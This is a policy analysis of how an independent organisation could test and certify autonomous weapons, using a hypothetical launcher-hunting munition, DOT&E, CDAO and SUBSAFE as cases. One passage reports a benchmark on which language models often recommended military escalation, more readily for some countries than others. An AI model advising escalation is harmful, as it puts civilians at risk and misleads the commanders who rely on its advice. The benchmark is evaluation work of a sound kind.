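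### What a range cannot reproduce

Even an attack on the right target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Testers can help to estimate the harm. Suppose warhead trials show that fragments are dangerous out to 30 metres, an area of about 2,800 square metres. That area would contain an average of 0.03 people on farmland with ten people outdoors per square kilometre, and 14 in a town centre with 5,000 per square kilometre.

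The military advantage of a strike depends on what else is happening in the battle. If aircraft are due to cross a valley at six, destroying a launcher there at half past five may save a crew. By nine the aircraft are home, and the same launcher may matter much less. The ICRC accepts that planners can judge a strike's value as part of a larger coordinated attack, and gives the example of loitering weapons sent against enemy radars. But the larger attack has to be a finite event with defined limits, so planners could not count the value of winning the war.

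The launcher hunter's commander has to weigh all this before launch, without knowing which launcher the munition will find or who will be near it. The ICRC says that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its search area and at any time during its flight, must be lawful. In practice, the commander would have to imagine the least valuable launcher in the search area parked in the most crowded place. If a village market would make that strike excessive, the commander has to exclude the village from the search area or delay the flight until the market closes.

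Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as verifying targets, choosing less harmful weapons and cancelling attacks that turn out to be unlawful. Testers can help by comparing weapons. Suppose operators with a video link stop nine in ten of the launcher hunter's mistaken dives, which cuts false engagements to one flight in 10,000. The ICRC thinks the law may require an army to use another weapon if that weapon lets a person intervene and so reduces civilian harm. A commander with a working link would therefore need a good reason to use the unsupervised version. If the enemy is jamming the link, the supervised version may not be feasible.

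The ICRC also says that technical safeguards alone do not fulfil this duty. A runtime monitor may pass every test, but the commander still has to check whether refugees have entered the weapon's operating area since morning.

### The operating envelope as a legal condition

Lawyers would approve the launcher hunter only for the uses they have examined. The limits in its operating envelope would become conditions of the approval, along with others that come from the law.

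| Condition of use | Legal reason | Evidence the lawyers need |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only the two named types of launcher | They are military objectives by nature | Recognition tests that include lookalikes |
| Fly only in daylight, with at most fifty other vehicles on the route | Elsewhere, attacks on civilian vehicles may be foreseeable | False-engagement rates for each condition |
| Keep villages and markets out of the search area | Even a correct strike could cause excessive harm | Warhead trials and current information about where people are |
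| Launch within thirty minutes of the last check of the area | The commander's assessment may go out of date | Records of how quickly traffic and crowds change |
| Use the video link whenever it works | It is a feasible way to reduce harm | Abort trials with ordinary operators |

If the weapon flew outside these conditions, the original review would no longer support the attack, and the commander would need other grounds for believing it lawful. The flight would not automatically be illegal, since snow over an empty plain, for example, might endanger nobody.

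### Callahan's case for testing

Callahan wants testers to ask whether a specific system performs its task lawfully in a specific context, a question they can answer, instead of whether AI can be trusted. He compares AI with air power and precision weapons, which also raised legal doubts until armies developed new tactics and procedures. He recommends testing recognition software on thousands of ambiguous scenes and having red teams try to trick AI systems into breaking the law.

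Callahan proposes testing the reasoning of software that plans attacks. If a command post is near a school, testers could check whether the software suggests a smaller munition, a different angle of attack or a method without explosives. They could also check whether it advises against a strike that would cause excessive harm. Callahan cites a benchmark that his employer, Scale AI, developed with CSIS. Language models tested on it often recommended escalation, and did so more readily for the United States and Britain than for China, Russia or India.

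His approach works best when the correct answer is visible, as it is for a launcher and a timber lorry. It works less well for another of his examples, a convoy of identical pickup trucks that either civilians or irregular fighters might drive. If the only difference is who is driving and why, training on more images can't help the software tell them apart. Testers could still measure how often the software reports that it cannot tell. A proportionality benchmark has a similar limit, because it measures agreement with the experts who wrote the answers. It could identify software that fails to account for schools, but a good score would not make a later strike proportionate.

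Callahan also treats human oversight as crucial, and in his examples the software mostly advises a commander. Nobody can reject the launcher hunter's choice, so his argument supports that weapon less well. Scale AI sells AI testing, which gives him an interest in the conclusion, but his proposals should still be judged on their merits.

The UN's disarmament research institute has compiled realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons, each with legal questions, and planned four workshops on them during the 2026 talks, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. To try his approach, an assurance organisation could turn these scenarios into test flights and ask lawyers to answer the questions before they see the results.

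### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people.

Its case against targeting people is that a soldier's legal protection depends heavily on context. The law forbids attacks on anyone who is surrendering, wounded or unconscious. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it and fire. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, others as a request to talk. Testers could stage some of these scenes with actors, but they could never list them all, and they have far fewer real examples of surrender than of lorries.

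A defender of such weapons could reply that frightened soldiers also misread surrender, and that a machine might make fewer mistakes. That is possible, but showing it would take very good evidence, and some opponents would object whatever the error rate. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

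The argument about unpredictable weapons is less convincing where it relies on probability. The ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of a complex swarm whose behaviour is known only as a set of probabilities, but gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land in a given place. It is better to ask whether testers have measured those probabilities in the conditions of use, and whether they are low enough.

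The demand for explanation is harder to satisfy because engineers can't fully explain why a neural network scores one lorry higher than another. A strict reading would therefore rule out the launcher hunter however well it performed. But the position paper also describes the necessary understanding in more practical terms, such as how the sensors work, what the target profile contains and how weather or deception affects them. Testers could supply most of this information.

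Under the ICRC's proposals, other autonomous weapons would remain legal if they attacked only targets that are military objectives by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time and over a limited area, with a person able to intervene. The launcher hunter attacks the right kind of target and has a time limit and a search area, but it would not comply because it passes about fifty other vehicles per flight and has no supervisor. The version that hunts warships in a cleared area of sea would come much closer to complying, though it too would need someone able to stop it. The ICRC says these limits largely match current practice, since most autonomous weapons operate where civilians are absent or kept out.

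The ICRC also draws on the history of mines, which it regards as simple autonomous weapons. States restricted landmines in 1980 and added rules on fencing, monitoring and active life in 1996. Most then decided these safeguards were not enough to protect people, and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a mine can wait for years whereas the launcher hunter has fuel for half an hour. Given that difference, the history of mines is also an argument for strict time limits.

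The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) answers promises of more humane weapons by pointing to widespread devastation in today's most technologically advanced wars. That devastation is a fair reason to distrust such promises, but it doesn't show whether a particular autonomous weapon would do more or less harm than the weapon it replaces.

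### A duty that begins before war

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states have duties to one another before any fighting starts. They may prepare to defend their people, but must do so in ways that reduce the risk of starting or fighting a war unjustly. Rigorous testing and legal review before deployment are therefore moral duties, even if no treaty requires them. Testers should also compare the AI with human operators and other alternatives.

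The article adds a duty to develop weapons without frightening rivals into skipping their own tests. Rivals can't see what software a drone runs the way they can count tanks by satellite. A neighbour that hears boasts about the launcher hunter might assume the worst and field its own version after only fifty test flights. The article recommends avoiding talk of an arms race, publishing the testing process, sharing methods for safely shutting weapons down, and perhaps letting outsiders watch a system operate.

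The case for testing first is strong, but the article's advice about rivals may achieve less than intended. The article suggests that a public commitment to testing can serve as a "costly signal", but a state can easily make a promise that nobody can check. Full test results would be more convincing, but they might also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, for example by moving its launchers at dusk. A state could instead publish its limit on false engagements, the number of test flights and the rules for stopping a programme, and keep the weapon's weaknesses secret.

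### Does assurance make bad weapons respectable?

People who think some autonomous weapons should not exist may object to an assurance organisation altogether. Once officials can say that experts have tested a weapon, debate may shift from whether the army should have it to whether its error rate is low enough. After an accident, ministers could also cite the certificate in their defence. States spent years refining safeguards for landmines before most of them agreed to a ban, which gives this worry some support. The ICRC makes a related point, that legal reviews are essential but cannot replace international limits.

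The best reply is that armies already have autonomous weapons and would keep them even if nobody tested them. Tests can also supply evidence for a ban, for example by showing that the launcher hunter keeps attacking school buses. Enforcing a ban also requires testing. To find out whether a munition would break a ban on weapons that target people, somebody has to show it a group of soldiers with no launcher nearby and record whether it dives at them.

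This is a good answer to people whose objection depends on how the weapon performs, but not to those who believe a machine should never select a human being to kill, because they would still object if it passed every test. The organisation could at least avoid claiming to have settled the matter. It could report that the launcher hunter makes fewer than one false engagement in a thousand flights under stated conditions, and leave lawyers to decide whether the weapon is lawful and elected officials to decide whether the country should own it.

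### The UN talks in late 2026

States negotiate over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss the elements of a possible agreement. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the treaty's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

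The CCW GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling Text* (2025) called for testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations, and for legal review of changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects and attacks targets. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by July 2026 the draft referred to testing in realistic and variable operational environments. It also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, which would leave each state to decide what counts as adequate.

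The July draft may not match what states adopted. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The chair said the final version includes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that its use and expected effects can be understood in different circumstances. That requirement would be hard to meet without testing. Türkiye said the elements create no new legal obligations, according to a separate United Nations transcript.

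Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but decisions under the convention require consensus. The expert group will instead draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Any international duty to test would probably come after that, so for now an army that wants to field a launcher hunter has to set its own standard of proof.

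## What powers and independence would it need?

Once an army has set its standard of proof, someone must have the power to hold a weapon back until it meets that standard. Suppose that six weeks before the launcher hunter is due to be deployed, testers discover that it attacks a tanker on one dusk flight in fifty. The general who asked for it wants it on time, and the programme manager, who must deliver it on cost and on schedule, has already promised it. Whether the weapon is held back will depend on whether the testers can get the flight data without asking permission, who pays them, who reads their report, and whether the weapon can ship without their signature.

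### From Maven's testers to the Super Intelligence Office

Project Maven's testers worked inside the project and had no formal power over a release. They could hold back the vendor's faulty update because the rest of the team agreed to wait. Persuasion might not have been enough if the project's leaders had already promised the update to a commander.

JAIC, founded in 2018, gave AI testing its own chief and a staff that served many projects. In 2022 CDAO took over the work of JAIC, the chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*. The new office reported to the deputy secretary of defense instead of the chief information officer. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, later said this was meant to create an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's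 *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*.

CDAO could publish frameworks, lend tools and train people, but it could not block a weapon. An office that can only advise needs senior people to listen, so its place in the hierarchy matters a great deal.

In August 2025 the department moved CDAO down a level, under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that this treated AI as a research project. Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office "move much more quickly". Both were arguing about how fast the armed forces would adopt AI. For assurance, it matters more that CDAO's testers now work for Michael, who also oversees DARPA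 and is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A tester who finds a serious fault in a new weapon may therefore be reporting it to the person who backed the weapon.

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a reorganisation in January 2026 put more innovation offices under Michael and replaced three overlapping oversight bodies with a single "Action Group" that he leads. The three bodies oversaw innovation and did not certify weapons, so nobody lost a veto, but people who disagree with Michael have fewer places to take the disagreement. CDAO had already abolished its own chief technology officer's directorate after a review of inefficiencies, and DefenseScoop could not establish where the staff and their duties had gone (*Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*).

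On 13 November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The announcement describes the office's job as giving troops AI tools "at speed and scale" and does not mention testing (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Existing programmes continue, so the new name changes little. The office has also become less transparent. Vincent found that its new website names only two officials, and spokespeople would not tell her who runs the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source told her that several senior posts were empty. A supplier or congressional aide with evidence of a fault in Maven now has no publicly named head of the system to report it to.

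### Ten projects and seven empty posts

The best outside look at this work is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. It examines how the department carries out "Responsible AI", a policy built on six tenets from a 2021 memo. Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten organisations about one AI project each. The organisations were the five armed services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the counts.

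| What GAO asked about | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some; four had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four projects had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| An oversight body, in written guidance | Nine had one or had begun to set one up |
| Oversight activities, in written guidance | Seven had taken steps towards them |

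At least two organisations must therefore have had or planned an oversight body without taking any steps to give it work. The four offices that had identified no risks may have harmless projects, or may not have looked for risks.

GAO warns against generalising from ten projects when the department had reported 378, and CDAO officials thought the true total was higher. Even if GAO had picked its ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 12% to 74% of all projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The survey ended in the month that CDAO moved, so it cannot show whether the move helped or hurt.

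The report is stronger evidence about the office that was supposed to help these projects, because its facts come from CDAO's own records and officials. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an ethicist. By February 2026 CDAO had filled three, or one for every 126 of the 378 projects, and its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

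The council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it meets. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four organisations told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said there was too little information about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

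CDAO officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, and to streamline policy barriers. One team can do both, but a person who has to clear obstacles for the launcher hunter will find it awkward to hold it back. The tenets themselves have little force because, as Czyz pointed out, they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction".

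The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October, NPR reports. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That might justify shorter reviews, but it is a weaker defence of a council that doesn't meet, because the lapse may have slowed the Air Force down. Its officials said they had trouble getting other organisations' practices while building their own oversight system.

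### What DOT&E can and cannot stop

DOT&E has much firmer legal powers than CDAO. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it distrusted test results from services that wanted the weapons. The President nominates the director, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The law entitles the director to see the department's test records and to send reports to the Secretary and Congress that the buyers have not edited.

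For a major weapon programme, operational testing cannot begin until the director has approved the test plan and its level of funding in writing. The department cannot go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported on the results. The law also keeps the manufacturer's staff out of operational tests, except in jobs they would do in a war.

These rules make the department wait for a report before it orders full production, but it can go ahead even if the report is bad. Many weapons can also be delivered during the wait. The department approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, more than four years later than planned, partly because trials in a simulator had run late. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered about 1,000 aircraft under low-rate production.

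A cheap munition might fall outside the rules. If the launcher hunter costs $100,000 and the army buys 500 a year, the annual bill is $50 million, whereas major programmes cost billions. The director could still add it to DOT&E's oversight list, but someone in the office would have to notice it and have time for it. The law also doesn't explicitly cover the "middle tier", a fast-track purchasing route. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

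Even so, the right to report is worth having. If DOT&E wrote that the launcher hunter attacks tankers at dusk, members of Congress would know before they voted on next year's funding, and generals could not later claim they hadn't been told. The power works only if the office has the staff to find the fault and someone outside it is willing to act on the report.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. In his memo he projected savings of $300 million a year and told the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, but its legal duties did not change.

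The office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by September 2025. Meanwhile its oversight list, which had held between 237 and 266 programmes for several years, fell from 265 to 173. That is about 3.8 programmes per civilian post, up from 2.1 before the cuts, although some of those posts are administrative and the count excludes military staff.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, reports that the changes left action officers with more programmes, or with programmes in fields they did not know. When a support contract stopped, the office had trouble accessing test data for about two months. It also lost secure rooms, which made classified programmes harder to oversee. GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. But one of the two directorates the office closed had handled emerging technologies, and would probably have been responsible for an autonomous munition.

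The list is shorter partly for innocent reasons, such as finished tests, cancelled programmes and mergers. GAO identified a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a weapon that had. Such a case would be hard to find because the office best placed to document those faults lost its staff.

The department can fairly reply that DOT&E mostly oversees tests. The services' own operational test agencies still carry out the trials, and they don't work for programme managers. But they do answer to the leaders of services that want the weapons, which is why Congress wanted an outside office.

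The reorganisation also removed deputy directors, who ranked roughly equal to a two-star general. Action officers two or three levels below them now do the deputies' work as well as their own. A general will find it easier to ignore a civilian of that grade who says a test is inadequate. The National Academies also considered rank when they advised the Air Force in 2023 to appoint a general or senior civilian to champion AI testing. This person was to have expertise in both AI and testing, and enough authority and money to get testing into programmes from the start.

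The Pentagon proposed cutting DOT&E's budget by two-thirds in its 2027 request, according to the Arms Control Association. A director with a tiny staff could still approve test plans, but would have to approve many with little scrutiny or let them pile up. An assurance organisation therefore needs some protection for its staff and budget as well as legal independence.

### How the Navy certifies submarines

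The US Navy has given one group of safety officials the power to keep a vessel in port. The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving trial on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed, and that spray from it had shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines. During the boat's last shipyard stay, inspectors had checked 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14% below standard. That rate implied some 400 bad joints, but no one checked the rest before the Thresher sailed.

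The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme later that year. Its aim is narrow: keep the sea out of the boat, and make sure that the boat can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with the reactor and the weapons. Within its boundary, SUBSAFE works roughly as follows:

- The programme manager controls money and schedule, but can choose only among technical solutions that a separate technical authority has accepted.
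- An independent safety and quality office checks the evidence and runs the audits.
- Evidence has to be something another person can verify, such as a measurement or a signed record of a weld inspection. An experienced welder's word that the joint is sound does not count.
- Auditors examine each boat before its sea trials, and audit the shipyards and other organisations that do the work.
- Any later work inside the boundary reopens the certification for the parts it touches. A boat that has missed certain inspections may not dive to its full depth.

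Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. USS Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, but it had not been certified.

SUBSAFE's record is impressive, but the comparison with 1915 overstates its effect because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. In the 18 years between the Second World War and SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines in accidents: the Cochino after battery explosions, the Stickleback after a collision, and the Thresher. Only the Thresher's loss was clearly the kind SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, about 3.5 would be expected in the 63 years since, and the chance of having none would be about 3%. SUBSAFE probably deserves much of the credit,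 but these figures alone can't prove it, because a rate based on a single sinking is very uncertain and submarine design has improved for other reasons.

### Which parts of a weapon are like a hull?

A submarine's hull suits this treatment because it changes slowly. A weld that passes inspection will stay much the same until someone cuts into it or the sea corrodes it, and engineers know how fast steel corrodes. They also know what the hull has to withstand, because pressure rises predictably with depth. The launcher hunter's recognition software, by contrast, may change completely in an afternoon. Even if the software stays the same, the traffic below changes, and engineers have no formula for predicting it.

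Autonomous weapons also differ from submarines in their numbers and in the incentives to inspect them. The Navy has about 70 submarines, each worth billions of dollars, so it can afford a team of auditors for every boat. An army may own thousands of munitions that each cost less than the auditors' salaries. Submariners also want the inspections because they are aboard. The lorry drivers under the launcher hunter's flight path are at risk too, but they have no contact with its programme manager and can't press for inspections.

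Some parts of the munition, like a hull, should rarely change: the runtime monitor, the arming circuit, the abort link and the check that compares the search area with the commander's signed order. The organisation could certify these parts the way the Navy certifies a hull, and review the certification whenever anyone alters them.

The organisation could apply SUBSAFE's separation of powers and rules about evidence to the recognition software, but each certificate would cover only one version, so it could not last as long as a SUBSAFE certificate. If the makers issued an update every month and the full tests took six weeks, the newest certified version would always be out of date, so the organisation would have to certify most updates on automated tests alone.

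### Britain spreads the duty

Britain's main rules for military AI give duties to people throughout the Ministry of Defence and do not create a central certifier. The ministry published them in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The ministry's main organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their own organisation applies the rules. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their systems and plan how to test them, and more serious risks go to more senior people. Safety regulators keep their existing roles.

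The advantage of this arrangement is that the people who know how a loitering munition works have to think about its risks, and can't leave them to a distant office that first sees the weapon a month before delivery. But a Responsible AI Senior Officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system. And if the army's officer and the navy's officer accept different error rates for the same recognition software, someone above them has to notice the difference.

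A safety argument can go badly wrong when nobody independent examines it properly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument of the kind an assurance organisation would use. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer had left more than 40% of the hazards open. The company hired as independent adviser had supported the case without reading the key reports, so neither the case nor the adviser revealed the danger.

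The ministry responded by creating the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. Britain uses this independent regulator to decide whether military aircraft are fit to fly, but relies on a distributed system for the ethical risks of AI. The launcher hunter's airworthiness could therefore be checked more independently than its ability to recognise a tanker.

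### Four designs

These offices suggest four ways to set up an assurance organisation.

| Design | Authority | Funding | Access to data | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, like CDAO | Publishes guidance and offers help, which projects may ignore | Its parent office's budget | Whatever projects agree to share | Leaders stop listening or leave its posts empty |
| Independent reporter, like DOT&E | Approves test plans and reports to the Secretary and Congress | Its own budget for staff; programmes pay for much of the testing | A legal right to records | Officials field the weapon anyway, use a route outside its mandate, or cut its staff |
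| Certifier with a veto, like SUBSAFE | No certificate, no use | A budget that the programme manager can't cut | Missing evidence means no certificate | It gives way under pressure, or asks for evidence that nobody can collect |
| Embedded service, like Maven's testers | Persuasion inside the project | The project's budget | The earliest and fullest | It comes to share the project's deadlines and assumptions |

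Each arrangement would handle the launcher hunter's trouble at dusk differently. Embedded testers would tell the engineers the same afternoon, and the engineers might have a fix within a week. But if the project's leader decided to ship the munition anyway, people outside the project might never hear of the problem. An adviser could recommend a daylight limit, but in a document that the crew never sees. A reporter would tell Congress, perhaps after the first strikes. Only the certifier could stop the munition from flying at dusk, and only if its own testers had flown it then, which the embedded team is more likely to have done.

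An army's assurance organisation could have some staff work alongside the engineers from the start and others, who had no part in the design, judge the result. Somebody who has spent two years helping to fix a weapon's recognition software will tend to believe that it works. If the organisation had only a few dozen specialists, it could rotate them between the two roles, so that a person who advises on one munition judges a different one the next year.

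### A veto over a few things

It makes sense to limit the organisation's veto to the evidence on false engagements, the runtime monitor and the means of human control, because bystanders have no say in how the weapon is used. The organisation can report on everything else, such as whether the launcher hunter destroys enough launchers, which commanders can judge for themselves.

The Secretary of Defense, but not the programme manager, should be able to overrule the testers, because unelected testers should not have the last word on what a country may use in a war. The Secretary would have to do so in writing, state the measured error rate, set an end date and send a copy to Congress. For example, a letter might allow the launcher hunter to fly at dusk for thirty days. At 500 flights a year, that is about 41 flights. If they all took place at dusk, with one false engagement per fifty flights,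 the Secretary should expect about 0.8 wrongful attacks. Accepting that risk may be right in an emergency, but the Secretary could not claim afterwards to have been unaware of it.

Another serious risk is that a certifier will always ask for more evidence, because it is blamed for every accident but not for the soldiers who die waiting for a system. It would help to set the pass marks before testing starts and to give the organisation a deadline for each decision, after which the case goes to the Secretary with whatever evidence exists. A missed deadline should not count as approval, or a programme could get its certificate by sending its data late.

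The organisation's funding has to come from a source the programme manager does not control. If each test flight costs $20,000, the 2,995 clean flights for the launcher hunter would cost about $60 million, more than the army spends on the munition in a year. A manager who had to pay for them would have a strong incentive to decide that 600 were enough. Congress could give the organisation its own budget line, but DOT&E's experience suggests that this isn't enough. A legal minimum for its staff and a fixed term for its director would make it harder to weaken the organisation without a vote in Congress.

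It would also need enforceable rights. Contracts should oblige suppliers to hand over a working copy of every software version, the scores behind each decision and the records of failed tests. Without these, a proprietary model can leave testers in the position the Air Force described to GAO. After the weapon enters service, the organisation should be able to narrow the operating envelope on the day of an accident, because crews could otherwise fly the munition at dusk for months until the next annual review.

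### The Senate framework and the 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed giving DOT&E a larger role in this work. The committee's draft defence bill includes rules on human supervision, and would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt, and that they are robust enough to minimise failures. An office that can only report failures cannot ensure that a weapon will work, so the bill would need either to give DOT&E a veto or to assign it a more modest duty.

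The draft would also create a repository of incidents, including unintended behaviour and near misses. For the launcher hunter, this could reveal a rise in near misses across several units even if each had seen only one or two. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but forbade the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of the text came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the draft also drew on a proposal by Mark Kelly, another Democrat, who wanted people to keep authority over lethal force.

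The committee proposed new duties for DOT&E in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting most of the office's funding. In October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to keep strong safeguards in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

The House Armed Services Committee released the bill's final text on 8 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) does not mention the Senate's framework in its section headings on research and testing, though the framework could have survived elsewhere in the very long bill. The headings do cover an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes, a repository for test data, and DOT&E's deputy directors. GAO had asked Congress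 to consider the deputy directors' loss of rank.

DOT&E relies on a test data repository that a contractor manages, and GAO had asked whether it needs its own. The bill's heading instead places the repository in the Test Resource Management Center, which belongs to Michael's side of the department. That could still work well, and shared data would spare programmes from repeating tests. But the office that promotes new weapons would then hold much of the evidence about them. An assurance organisation would therefore need a legal right to retrieve records, such as those of the launcher hunter's dusk flights, without that office's permission.

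## How would it work with the people who buy weapons, and would it slow them down?

An assurance organisation would depend on the people who buy a weapon, even if it had a legal right to the weapon's test records, because the buyers write the contract, set the schedule and usually pay for the tests. Any delay would depend mainly on when the organisation started work. Joining the launcher hunter's programme while planners were still writing the requirements might delay the first munitions by about two months, while joining after the makers had finished the design could delay them by well over a year.

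### How a programme buys a weapon

A December 2025 GAO report found that the plans used to win funding for weapons programmes regularly include optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will do in tests. A manager who has promised that a weapon will test well has little reason to look for its faults. Navy testers told GAO that many programmes put off testing while they deal with other problems, and that the system gives managers no incentive to call in testers sooner.

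Since 2020 the Department of Defense has let programmes choose between several buying routes. Three matter most here:

- **The main route** is for large programmes such as ships and fighters. The manufacturer and the government run developmental tests while the design takes shape. Operational testers usually work with the first small batch of production weapons, before full-rate production.
- **The fast track**, officially the "middle tier", is for prototypes and nearly finished weapons that a programme can deliver within about five years. Testing follows a similar order, but programmes can trim the steps.
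- **The software route** begins with a planning phase, in which the programme writes a test strategy. Developers then release software in short cycles and test as they go.

The launcher hunter's airframe and warhead could take the fast track while its recognition software takes the software route. Each part could then pass its own tests without anyone checking whether the newest software overheats the munition's small processor. One office therefore has to be responsible for testing the complete weapon.

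### A fault from month three

Suppose the launcher hunter's makers choose a cheap camera in month three, and it cannot distinguish tankers from launchers at dusk. If testers are already involved, they can find the fault with a few hundred dusk images, and the makers lose two weeks choosing a better camera. If testers first arrive for the operational trials in month thirty, the makers have to replace the camera, retrain the software and refit the 200 munitions they have already built, which might take nine months. The programme will record this as a nine-month delay in operational testing, although the mistake was more than two years old when the testers found it.

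GAO makes the same argument about real programmes and compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine". In June 2025 the department expected 79 of its major programmes to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from ten in 2019. Programmes often cite problems found in testing as a reason for delay. The department and the Navy complained that GAO's draft also blamed testing unfairly, so GAO clarified that the delays have several causes, including technical problems that programmes discover late.

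Testers who arrive late also struggle to get data. Air Force testers told GAO that they rely on the buyers to obtain a supplier's data and models through the contract, and that negotiating for them has sometimes taken an extra year. A supplier that has already won the contract can demand a high price for them. If the launcher hunter's contract left out the match scores, testers would see that the munition had dived at one tanker, but not how close it had come to diving at the others.

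Testers cause some of the delay themselves. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had traditionally not shared their findings until the final report was signed. If signing takes three months, engineers spend that time building on a fault the testers already know about. An assurance organisation should tell engineers about a fault the same day and keep the formal report for the people who decide on the weapon's use.

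### GAO's comparison with leading companies

GAO compared the department's testing policies with the practices of leading companies that make complex products that combine hardware and software. These companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. They use digital twins and "digital threads", which link a product's design, manufacturing and test data. They aim first for a "minimum viable product", with just enough features to be worth delivering, and improve it in later rounds.

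The department's policies reflected some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but reflected them much less for the main route and the fast track, which account for most spending on weapons. GAO also reviewed documents from eight programmes. Officials in nearly half the programmes said they had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, the overall plan for buying the weapon.

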